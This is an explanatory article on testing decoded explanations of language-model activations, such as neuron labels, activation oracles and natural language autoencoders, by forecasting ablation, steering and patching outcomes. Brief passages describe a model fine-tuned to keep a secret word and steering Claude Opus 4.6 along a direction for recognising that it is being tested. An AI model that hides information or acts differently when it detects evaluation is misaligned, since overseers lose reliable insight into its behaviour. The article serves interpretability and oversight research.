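# Scoring decoded explanations by how well they predict intervention outcomes

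## What decoded explanations and interventions are

A decoded explanation is a sentence that describes what some part of a language model's internal activity represents or does. A person or another model writes it. One way to test the explanation is to change that activity and check whether the language model's output changes as the explanation implies.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A companion model translated Opus 4.6's internal numbers at the line break, before any of the second line was written, into text that repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers took this as a sign that Opus 4.6 had already chosen its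 rhyme, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had found for the same couplet in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. If so, changing the numbers at the line break should change the rhyme, and it did in about half of the attempts.

### Activations, the residual stream and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. It then uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. GPT-2 small, an early model that Munigety (2026) uses for demonstrations in *From Correlation to Cause*, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, so a 15-token prompt produces 180 activations, one for each layer and position.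 Munigety notes that recording them is trivial, but nobody can reliably read them as one reads a sentence. The model whose activations researchers explain and change is the subject model, a term that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also uses.

Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers between them work on each position separately. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream, the later layers receive it just as they receive an earlier layer's output, and the rest of the run can continue as usual.

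One activation mixes many pieces of information, so researchers often look for a smaller unit to explain. One option is the neuron, a single unit inside an MLP layer, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that neurons typically have several unrelated functions. Another option is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction on the list is called a latent. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of about 131,000 latents per layer for Llama-3.1-8B, 32 times as many as an activation has numbers. A "feature" can be a neuron, a latent or any other direction in activation space that researchers treat as one thing to explain. A feature has a value at each token, and it "fires" where that value is high.

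### Where the explanations come from

Labels for single features are the oldest of the three main sources. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for neurons, and OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The method, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise it in *Automated Interpretability*, is to run text through the subject model, record how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and ask a second model, the explainer, for a short phrase describing what the neuron fires on. The same approach works for sparse autoencoder latents and has become cheap. The research group EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

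Some pipelines choose among several candidate labels. Li and colleagues do this with a simulator, a language model that reads a candidate and predicts how strongly the feature would fire on each token of a text. They keep the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real values. All of this evidence concerns which inputs activate the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead builds labels from how the feature affects the model's output. One of its methods fixes the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random snippets of text, finds the tokens whose scores change most, and gives that list to the explainer. Another method needs less compute because it gets token scores without running the model, by multiplying the feature's vector by the matrix that converts final activations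 into token scores.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, introduced, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one recorded activation at each placeholder, rescaled to the length of the vector already there. Training requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues assembled about a million examples of three kinds:

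- questions about an instruction that had shaped a conversation, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes-or-no questions adapted from existing classification datasets
- requests to predict the tokens just before or just after the recorded stretch of text

The oracles then managed some tasks unlike their training. In one, fine-tuning had taught the subject model to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles also guess, because nothing in their training teaches them to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) identifies vagueness as another fault, with some answers so generic that nothing could show them to be false. Such answers are useless for the tests described here.

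A natural language autoencoder, the tool behind the rabbit example, needs no questions with known answers. It has two parts, both starting as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer under study, reads only the description and produces a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to make that vector match the original, by reducing the average value of

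$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it samples descriptions and earns more reward the smaller the error they lead to.

Two untrained copies fail at this because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one breaks off, and they train both parts on these summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% means doing no better than always guessing the average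 activation. Joint training raises the figure to 60 to 80%, and a further penalty keeps the text close to ordinary language. The objective does not require the descriptions to be true. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a text can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it while misdescribing what it does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups oracles and natural language autoencoders as "activation verbalisers". A feature label describes a feature wherever it fires, so a forecast based on the label should hold, and be tested, across many prompts. A verbaliser's text describes one activation, at one token of one prompt, so the rabbit text supports a forecast only about that line break. Such text is also harder to check than a label. Anyone who doubts a label can look up the passages on which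 the feature fires, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which part of an activation led the verbaliser to write what it did.

### Ablation, steering and patching

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a run of the subject model, after which the rest of the run proceeds as usual. Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting its value to zero or to its average. Steering adds a direction to the activation, or raises a feature's value, to push the output a certain way. Patching replaces an activation with the one the model produced at the same place on a different text.

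Li and colleagues illustrate patching with two prompts, "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The experimenter runs the model on the Paris prompt but replaces an activation with one from the Rome run, then compares the new completion with the old one. If the later layers get the city from that activation, the answer should change from France to Italy.

Researchers often combine these operations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed a group of features they had labelled "Texas" and switched on a group labelled "California", taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

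The mouse edit was a case of steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the verbalizer's text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one resulting vector from the other gave a direction $\Delta$, which they added to the activation at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

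The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the length of the activation itself.

### Three kinds of claim

Explanations from any of these sources can contain three kinds of claim. A trigger claim is about the inputs that make a feature fire. Li and colleagues give the example of a direction that fires on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for which "city names" is a trigger claim. A content claim is about the information an activation carries, for instance that the activation at a line break contains the coming rhyme. An effect claim is about what the activation does to the output.

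Most automatic labels are trigger claims. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the usual methods look for correlations between a feature's activation and some property of the input. It also describes a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature whose trigger and effect are both easy to describe but do not match. It fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it turns the model's output towards war. This makes sense once both facts are known, because the feature promotes "war" in settings where the phrase is "trade war" or "bidding war". A reader who had only the trigger label would probably expect amplification to produce more talk of business.

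A content claim can also be true when the corresponding effect claim is false, and the clearest evidence comes from rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They first trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the last word of the second line from an activation. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme much better than probes a few tokens later, so the content claim holds for all three. They then patched the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never switched at any layer, although patching the last word of the first line worked well. Ma and Rui suggest that a probe can succeed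 where a patch fails because attention may copy the rhyme word's information to the line break without any later step reading it there.

Munigety applies the same caution to natural language autoencoders. If a description mentions a concept, we know that the verbalizer wrote about it, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a study of these autoencoders, uses "faithfulness" only for the individual claims in an explanation and deliberately excludes the question of whether the text describes the model's later computation.

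Of the three kinds of claim, only an effect claim is a prediction about an intervention. A trigger or content claim yields such a prediction only with a bridging assumption about how the model uses what it has detected or stored. In the rabbit case, the text at the line break supplied a content claim, roughly that a rabbit was coming. Expecting an edit to change the rhyme also required assuming that later layers use information from the line break to produce the final word. Ma and Rui's results cast doubt on that assumption for some models.

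### The parts of a test

The rabbit case can be turned into a formal test. The explanation is the verbalizer's text at the line break. The forecast states how a named output will change, and it is fixed before anyone has seen a result. Here, the forecast is that the second line will usually stop ending in "rabbit". The intervention is the mouse edit at a stated strength, and the outcome is what the model then writes. A score measures how well the forecast matches the outcome. Counting line endings is enough for a rhyme, but with freer text a person or another language model has to judge the match.

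The remaining part is a control, which measures how high the score would be without the explanation. One common choice is a push of the same size in a random direction. In an invented example, the unmodified model ends all 20 of its lines in "rabbit". The mouse edit removes the word from 16 lines, a score of 80%, and the random push removes it from 9, or 45%. Disturbing the model at all would then account for 45 of the 80 percentage points, and only the other 35 could count in favour of the explanation.

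## Why predicting or rebuilding activations is not enough

Most decoded explanations come with a quality score, but it rarely comes from an intervention. For a feature label, the score usually measures how well the label predicts where the feature fires. For a natural language autoencoder, it measures how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text. Both checks are easy to run at scale, but an explanation can do well on either while being wrong about how the activation affects the output.

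### Labels that predict activations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) is the classic test of activation scores. It is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns single neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had published labels for those neurons, each scored by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those predicted by GPT-4, acting as the simulator. About 1,700 labels, the top 0.6%, scored 0.8 or more, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of them.

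They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron fires on everything the label covers, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each one in a sentence. To test whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 decided whether the label covered it. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

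The labels contained some information, since randomly paired labels and neurons had an F1 of zero. But GPT-4's score didn't help distinguish better labels from worse ones. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, although a strong correlation was unlikely because all 300 labels had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1.

Huang and colleagues explain the gap by the size of the original test. GPT-4's score came from only ten examples: five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The label is too broad, but the test can reveal this only if one of the five random examples contains "2001". If a share $p$ of the corpus contains it, the chance of that is

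$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If $p$ were one in a thousand, the chance would be about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the label could get a perfect score despite a precision of only 0.50. Drawing test strings from the label itself would expose the fault immediately, because half of them would contain "2001".

### Swapping a neuron's value

Even a label with perfect precision and recall would be only a trigger claim. To find out whether the labelled neurons also affect the output, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, a form of patching in which the experimenter knows in advance what the new answer should be. They illustrate the method with a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year:

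1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's value.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one.
3. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

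The model has to solve the task perfectly without intervention, because otherwise a wrong answer could be the model's own mistake. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs of source and base inputs for which the swapped run gives the expected answer.

For their experiments, Huang and colleagues chose common concepts that covered about 80,000 of the labels, including numbers, verbs and locations. They built tasks that depended on each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense or naming a country's capital. A single neuron was unlikely to represent a whole concept, so they swapped groups of neurons. Within a layer, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, and then swapped the top 1%, the top 6%, and so on up to the whole layer. They compared this ranking with a random one and with one based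 on how selectively each neuron fired on the relevant words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where the labels beat chance but were still far behind the correlation ranking, which did well throughout. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the neurons did affect these tasks, and someone with the right data could find the ones that mattered, but the labels gave almost no help. Huang and colleagues point out that anyone who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit would do about as well choosing at random.

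The labels were not meant to describe effects, so the experiment refutes only the assumption that a neuron which detects years also supplies them to later layers. A failed swap also tests the neuron on only one task, and the neuron might matter in another. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected, which suggests that single neurons were too small a unit.

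### Why an association does not give the size of an effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why even a good measure of association cannot replace interventions, despite the success of the correlation ranking. Researchers often find the latents behind a behaviour by checking which ones vary with it across ordinary prompts, and then steer or ablate those latents. To go from the first step to the second, they need to know how much the output will change when the latent changes by a given amount.

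One way to get that number is to fit a straight line that predicts the output from the latent's value. The slope of the line, multiplied by the average size of the planned edit, gives the probe-implied change. The quantity that matters for an intervention is different. Write $H$ for the activation, $F(H)$ for the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and $\Delta(H)$ for the edit. For small edits, the average effect is

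$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where the gradient $\nabla F(H)$ records how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes. Guo and colleagues call $\alpha$ the attribution of the intervention.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which an activation has two numbers that are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly on those prompts, with a fitted slope of 1, but changing it alone has no effect. Data from ordinary prompts can't reveal this because the two numbers never differ there. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activation in a direction in which activations never vary across ordinary prompts, no statistic computed from those prompts can determine the size or sign of the effect.

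They identify two further sources of error. A straight line fitted across many prompts can have a different slope from the model's local response at any one of them. And when edit sizes differ between prompts, as in ablation, the largest edits may fall on prompts where the output is unusually sensitive or insensitive.

The errors are large in practice. Guo and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For latents chosen with FDFI, a statistical method for ranking features by importance, the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% of the slope, so the slope typically overstated the effect by a factor of 20 or more. Attribution matched the measured effects of small steering steps almost exactly. When the researchers ablated single latents, gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, while the probe did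 so in 17 to 35%. The probe scored low partly because it read only the final token, where many latents never fire, and the scoring counted a prediction of zero as an error.

Guo and colleagues give an example using Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing their main results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

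Gradients cannot fully replace interventions either. When the researchers steered at five times a latent's highest observed value, the real effect differed from the attribution by more than half for most latents. Association remains useful for finding candidates, as it was for Huang and colleagues. But a label is even less useful than a fitted slope for predicting the size of an effect, because a label like "fires on country names" contains no number.

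### Texts that rebuild an activation

Reconstruction seems a stricter check, because the text must contain enough detail to recover a long list of numbers. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, counts an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction".

Šekrst and Geld object that rebuilding an activation from a text tests whether the text is sufficient, when readers want to know whether it is faithful. A text is sufficient if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation, and faithful if the role it gives the activation is the one the activation plays in producing the output. They imagine a text that says the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then says the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first clause, which identifies the activation, but readers care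 about the second, which characterises it. Replacing the second clause with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector, regardless of whether the claim was true.

Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text changed the model's rhyme, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this does not answer the objection. They accept that such words affect the reconstruction, but say that the edit made the reconstructor produce an activation in a different region of activation space, and that the researchers learned what that region does only by steering the model and reading its output. A wrong description that produced the same activation would have had just as high a reconstruction score.

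This argument shows that a false explanation can score well, but how often that happens has to be measured. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from their verbalizer's texts and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, so the score responds to truth to some extent. But deleting a false claim related to the topic also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims help the reconstructor when they are close to the right subject, as true claims usually are. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

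*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, from an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and started another on deliberately implausible descriptions. By the end, the two explained 70% and 68% of the variance in the activations. A language model judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Two sets of texts can therefore be almost equally good for reconstruction even when the claims in one are judged plausible about a tenth as often.

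More training does not reliably make the explanations more informative. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several test scores while training autoencoders on Qwen3-8B. Every score rose steeply over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the autoencoders' texts became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a passage of prose had been written.

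One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to measuring how well an explanation predicts the outcome of an intervention. They showed the model multiple-choice questions in which a small square marked the correct option 30 times in a row and then marked a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again, to see whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then read the verbalizer's text and estimated whether the square had influenced the model. Scores on this test did not improve after the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

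### A line-up with one false claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also directly tests whether reconstruction can distinguish true accounts of an activation from false ones. The test uses a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and activations from 40 real conversations. Each comparison includes the verbalizer's own text, which the study assumes to be true, and up to eight rival texts. The reconstructor turns each text into a vector, and the texts are ranked by how closely their vectors match the direction of the real activation. The score is the share of rivals that the true text ranks above, so guessing would give 50%.

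The true text won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. In a harder test, another language model rewrote the true text to make one claim false while keeping almost every word the same. In one case, it only changed "trademark" to "copyright". The true text won 60.2% of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which is compatible with guessing and also with a modest ability to detect the false claim. There may be some ability, because swapping words without making a checkable claim false gave win rates between 48% and 51%.

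A single false claim is hard to catch because it barely increases the reconstruction error. The reconstructor's vector already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves that vector by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error, so the total error rises only to about $\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$ degrees. On average, a rival with one false claim added 0.06 degrees of error, far less than the 1.78 degrees added by a light paraphrase that kept every claim true. A description of a different activation added 23.86 degrees.

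The test was generous in one respect, because it compared each text with the real activation, which a human reader of the explanation never sees. But it covered only one autoencoder and one training run, and 119 of the 320 places for one-claim rivals stayed empty. A judge accepted only 48% of the one-claim rewrites as real changes of meaning. The most important limit here is that every false claim was about the transcript, such as the topic of the user's question, and anyone can check such a claim by reading the conversation. The test included no claims about what the model plans or what the activation does, and reconstruction could be better or worse at separating true claims of those kinds from false ones.

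Šekrst and Geld propose a way to connect such claims to an intervention. The experimenter edits only the characterising clause and passes both versions of the text through the reconstructor. If the two vectors are the same, the reconstruction score gives the clause no support. If they differ, the experimenter can steer the model along the difference, as in the mouse edit, and the model's output can then be evidence for or against the clause.

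### Injecting a concept and looking for it in the text

In another common test, the experimenter intervenes first, adding a known concept to the subject model's activations, and then checks whether the verbalizer's text mentions it. This reverses the order of a forecast test, where the explanation comes first and someone uses it to predict the output.

Bazzani and Mossing ran it with 58 concepts. For each one, they built a steering vector from 64 pairs of passages and added it at layer 12 while Qwen3-8B processed ordinary documents. The verbalizer then described the resulting activations at layer 24, and a language model judged whether the description mentioned the concept or drifted towards it. They left out xylophones because that vector did not make Qwen generate text about them. Excluding ineffective vectors matters because a verbalizer that fails to mention one has not necessarily missed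 anything.

A high score shows that the verbalizer's output depends on what is in the activation, not just on what kind of text is likely. This supports content claims but not effect claims. The injected vector is also usually strong and about a single topic, while the ordinary activations that people want explained may be much less clear.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar design to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested. They took activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested, subtracted activations on a matched prompt that did not, and steered the model along the resulting direction. On all six evaluations, the verbalizer's texts mentioned testing more often when the model was steered towards it and less often when it was steered away. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would respond in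 the same way, so the result leaves open whether the state is a "belief".

Performance on the reverse test can also get worse as the texts become more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase that rewarded accurate claims about the input, the texts became more accurate but mentioned injected concepts less often.

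## Turning an explanation into a forecast that can fail

Decoded explanations almost never mention interventions. "The model represents Russian" describes an activation but doesn't include a prediction of what the model will write once that activation has changed. Someone has to add that prediction and make it specific enough for some results to contradict it.

### Splitting an explanation into single claims

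Many labels are too vague to test as they stand. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Another was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. The forecaster has to choose a reading and write it down before the experiment, because otherwise they could pick whichever reading fits the result.

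A verbalizer's text is more likely to contain too many claims. In the rabbit case, the text at the line break ran to several paragraphs. It described a playful verse about an animal, mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" header that was not in the prompt, and repeatedly suggested "rabbit" as the ending. Almost any output would match some part of this. Splitting the text into separate claims solves this. Reading the prompt is enough to check the claims about the header and the tone, so only the claim about the ending needs an intervention.

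*Train the Model, Not the Reader* audits one claim at a time by replacing it with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. For a released Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoder, the audit detected an effect for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, although it probably missed some effects. An edit that changes more than its target can make the effect look several times larger. The mouse edit changed the rhyme word, a second rhyming word and the food, so we can't attribute its result to the rhyme word alone.

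Broader conclusions also need to be split into claims that can be tested separately. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) divides the idea that a model plans its rhymes into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. Jacopin tested seven combinations of small open models, feature dictionaries and rhymes. Only the first claim held up, and the position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. In two of the seven combinations, steering there was strong enough to change what the model wrote. The forecast "steering will change the rhyme" would have passed in those two without any evidence of planning.

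### Why a forecast needs a bridging assumption

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on one such conversation and found references to Russian in its explanations well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. They traced the behaviour to faulty training data, in which prompts translated into English still had replies in the original language.

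"The model represents Russian" doesn't predict what would have happened if someone had instead removed the Russian direction from one of those activations. If later layers use that activation to choose the reply's language, the reply should switch to English. If they get the language from another token, it should stay in Russian. If the direction helps the model write Russian but doesn't help choose the language, the reply should stay in Russian but get worse.

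A bridging assumption selects one of them. If $E$ is the explanation, $B$ the bridging assumption and $F$ the forecast, then

$$(E \land B) \Rightarrow F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lnot F \Rightarrow (\lnot E \lor \lnot B)$$

A failed forecast therefore shows that the explanation or the assumption is wrong, but not which one.

Experiments on language features show how much depends on the assumption. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated the two features most specific to a language. This made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had far less effect on other languages. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, except that ablating English features had almost no effect. Both studies measured how well the model predicts existing text, so they don't show which language it would reply in.

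Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, measured the language of the output. They gave Gemma-3-4B a prompt asking for a Ukrainian translation, but replaced the activation at the last token with one from a prompt asking for Russian. In the relevant layers, 50 sparse autoencoder features captured over 90% of the average difference between closely related target languages like these, but the output switched to Russian in at most 8% of cases. A comparable patch towards English at the same layer switched 76% of outputs to English. Qian and Scherrer warn that the missing effect does not mean the signal is absent, because other tokens may carry it or the switch may require changes at several layers.

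A backup pathway can also hide a component's effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another partly compensated by increasing its own effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models, though the amount varied between components. So a forecast that ablating a component will change the answer can fail even if that component normally helps produce the answer.

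*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that ablation does not trigger this compensation. In the paper's true-or-false task, some later units already opposed the main signal during ordinary runs, and removing the signal also removed their opposition. If this holds more widely, a forecaster could measure the opposing units first and predict a smaller effect.

The bridging assumption should be stated next to the forecast, specifically enough to test. For the Russian case, it might read, "Later layers determine the reply's language from the activation at this token, and no other token supplies the same information." An experimenter can test this by replacing the whole activation with one from a conversation that the model answered in English. If the reply is still in Russian, removing a single direction would reveal little about the explanation.

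Stating the assumption also lets readers object to it. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), if a model had no plan at an earlier position, intervening there would not change a later word in a predictable way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its steering vectors reliably changed the answers of a Qwen and a Llama model, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the activation, and steering at the natural size had little effect. A large intervention can apparently produce a predictable answer without recreating a state that the model normally uses.

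### What to fix before the run

**Layer and token.** In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line in early layers, but from about layer 30 onwards the intervention worked at the line break instead. The right position can also depend on the task. Huang and colleagues intervened at the number itself in some tasks and at the final token in others, because neurons labelled "numerical values" might detect numbers in the first layer and compare them in middle layers.

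**Intervention and strength.** Jacopin tried eight steering strengths, and the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across his seven combinations. An experimenter who can choose the strength after seeing the results will tend to report the one that gave the best results.

At Gemma's best layer, Ma and Rui's success rate varied from 40% to 90% across five pairs of rhymes, so a forecast about one couplet is quite different from one about couplets in general.

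A forecast should state which output will change, in which direction and by how much. In one of Jacopin's combinations, steering made the target word 157 times as likely, but its probability was still below one in 200,000. A forecast that the model would write the word would therefore be wrong, even though the word did become more likely. Jacopin counts an effect as behavioural only if the word's probability reaches at least 0.1. With sampled text, the forecaster must also decide what counts as a hit. *What's the plan?* counts any last word from the right rhyme family, so "house" would count as well as "mouse".

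A forecast can also include cases where an edit should leave the output unchanged. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) edited verbalizer texts for Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model, to predict either that the model would start to doubt its work or that it would continue. Each edit should change the output in one setting and leave it unchanged in the other. Before ordinary paragraphs, the doubt edit raised the share of continuations that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while the continue edit and a random vector each gave 6.5%. Before paragraphs that originally began with "Wait", the continue edit lowered the share from 96.5% to 74.2%, while the doubt edit left it at 96.7%.

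An explanation can imply side effects of an intervention. If a model plans towards a rhyme, changing the planned rhyme should also change the words leading up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering rhyme features changed the preceding words more than ordinary random sampling did in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in the two smallest models. Forecasting that the rest of the line will stay the same would therefore lower the score of a correct explanation.

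A small effect counts against an explanation only if the experiment could have detected a larger one. Jacopin replaced the entire activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme shifted in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, and the experiment could detect a shift of 1.4%. This is good evidence against a large effect at that token in those models.

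### Forecast formats

A yes-or-no forecast, such as "the last word will change", is the easiest to write and score, but a forecaster can score well without understanding the explanation. If 90% of edits change the output, always answering "yes" scores 90%. Li and colleagues train models to predict whether patching will change the output and also what the new output will be. The models don't predict a numerical measure of the difference.

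Choosing among several possible outcomes makes lucky guesses less likely and exposes changes in the wrong direction. But the list of options can give away the answer or omit what happens. With the options "rabbit", "mouse" and "other", about half of the successful mouse edits would have been counted as "other", because the model wrote "house" roughly as often as "mouse".

This format is strongest when the right option depends on something besides the edit. Shih and colleagues trained a model to update a hidden state after each of a series of moves, then edited that state inside the model without changing the visible text. If the model used the new value, the next move had to lead to one particular answer. The model gave that answer in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the next move was changed, the answer changed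 to match, which would not happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

A forecaster can also rank tokens by how much more likely the intervention will make them. Rankings capture changes too small to appear in the text and don't require a guess about size. But a forecaster can then get credit for predicting an effect that never matters, since a word that becomes 157 times as likely may top the list without ever appearing in the output.

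A probability, as in "I am 80% sure that most lines will end in 'mouse'", expresses how confident the forecaster is. This differs from a forecast of a rate, such as "80% of lines will end in 'mouse'". A suitable scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their actual confidence, but a single result can't show whether 80% was the right level.

A narrow numerical range excludes the most outcomes. Ahmad and colleagues measured a unit's effect with the main signal intact, removed and reversed. They fitted a straight line to these three points and used it to predict the effect at two intermediate signal strengths. The median error was 9% of the unit's full range of response. But those predictions relied on earlier measurements, and a verbal explanation usually contains no numbers. A forecaster who adds a range is therefore also testing their own assumptions about the size of the effect.

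For most decoded explanations, a reasonable compromise is to name the expected outcome and the minimum rate at which it should occur. This tests the explanation's content without requiring it to predict an exact rate.

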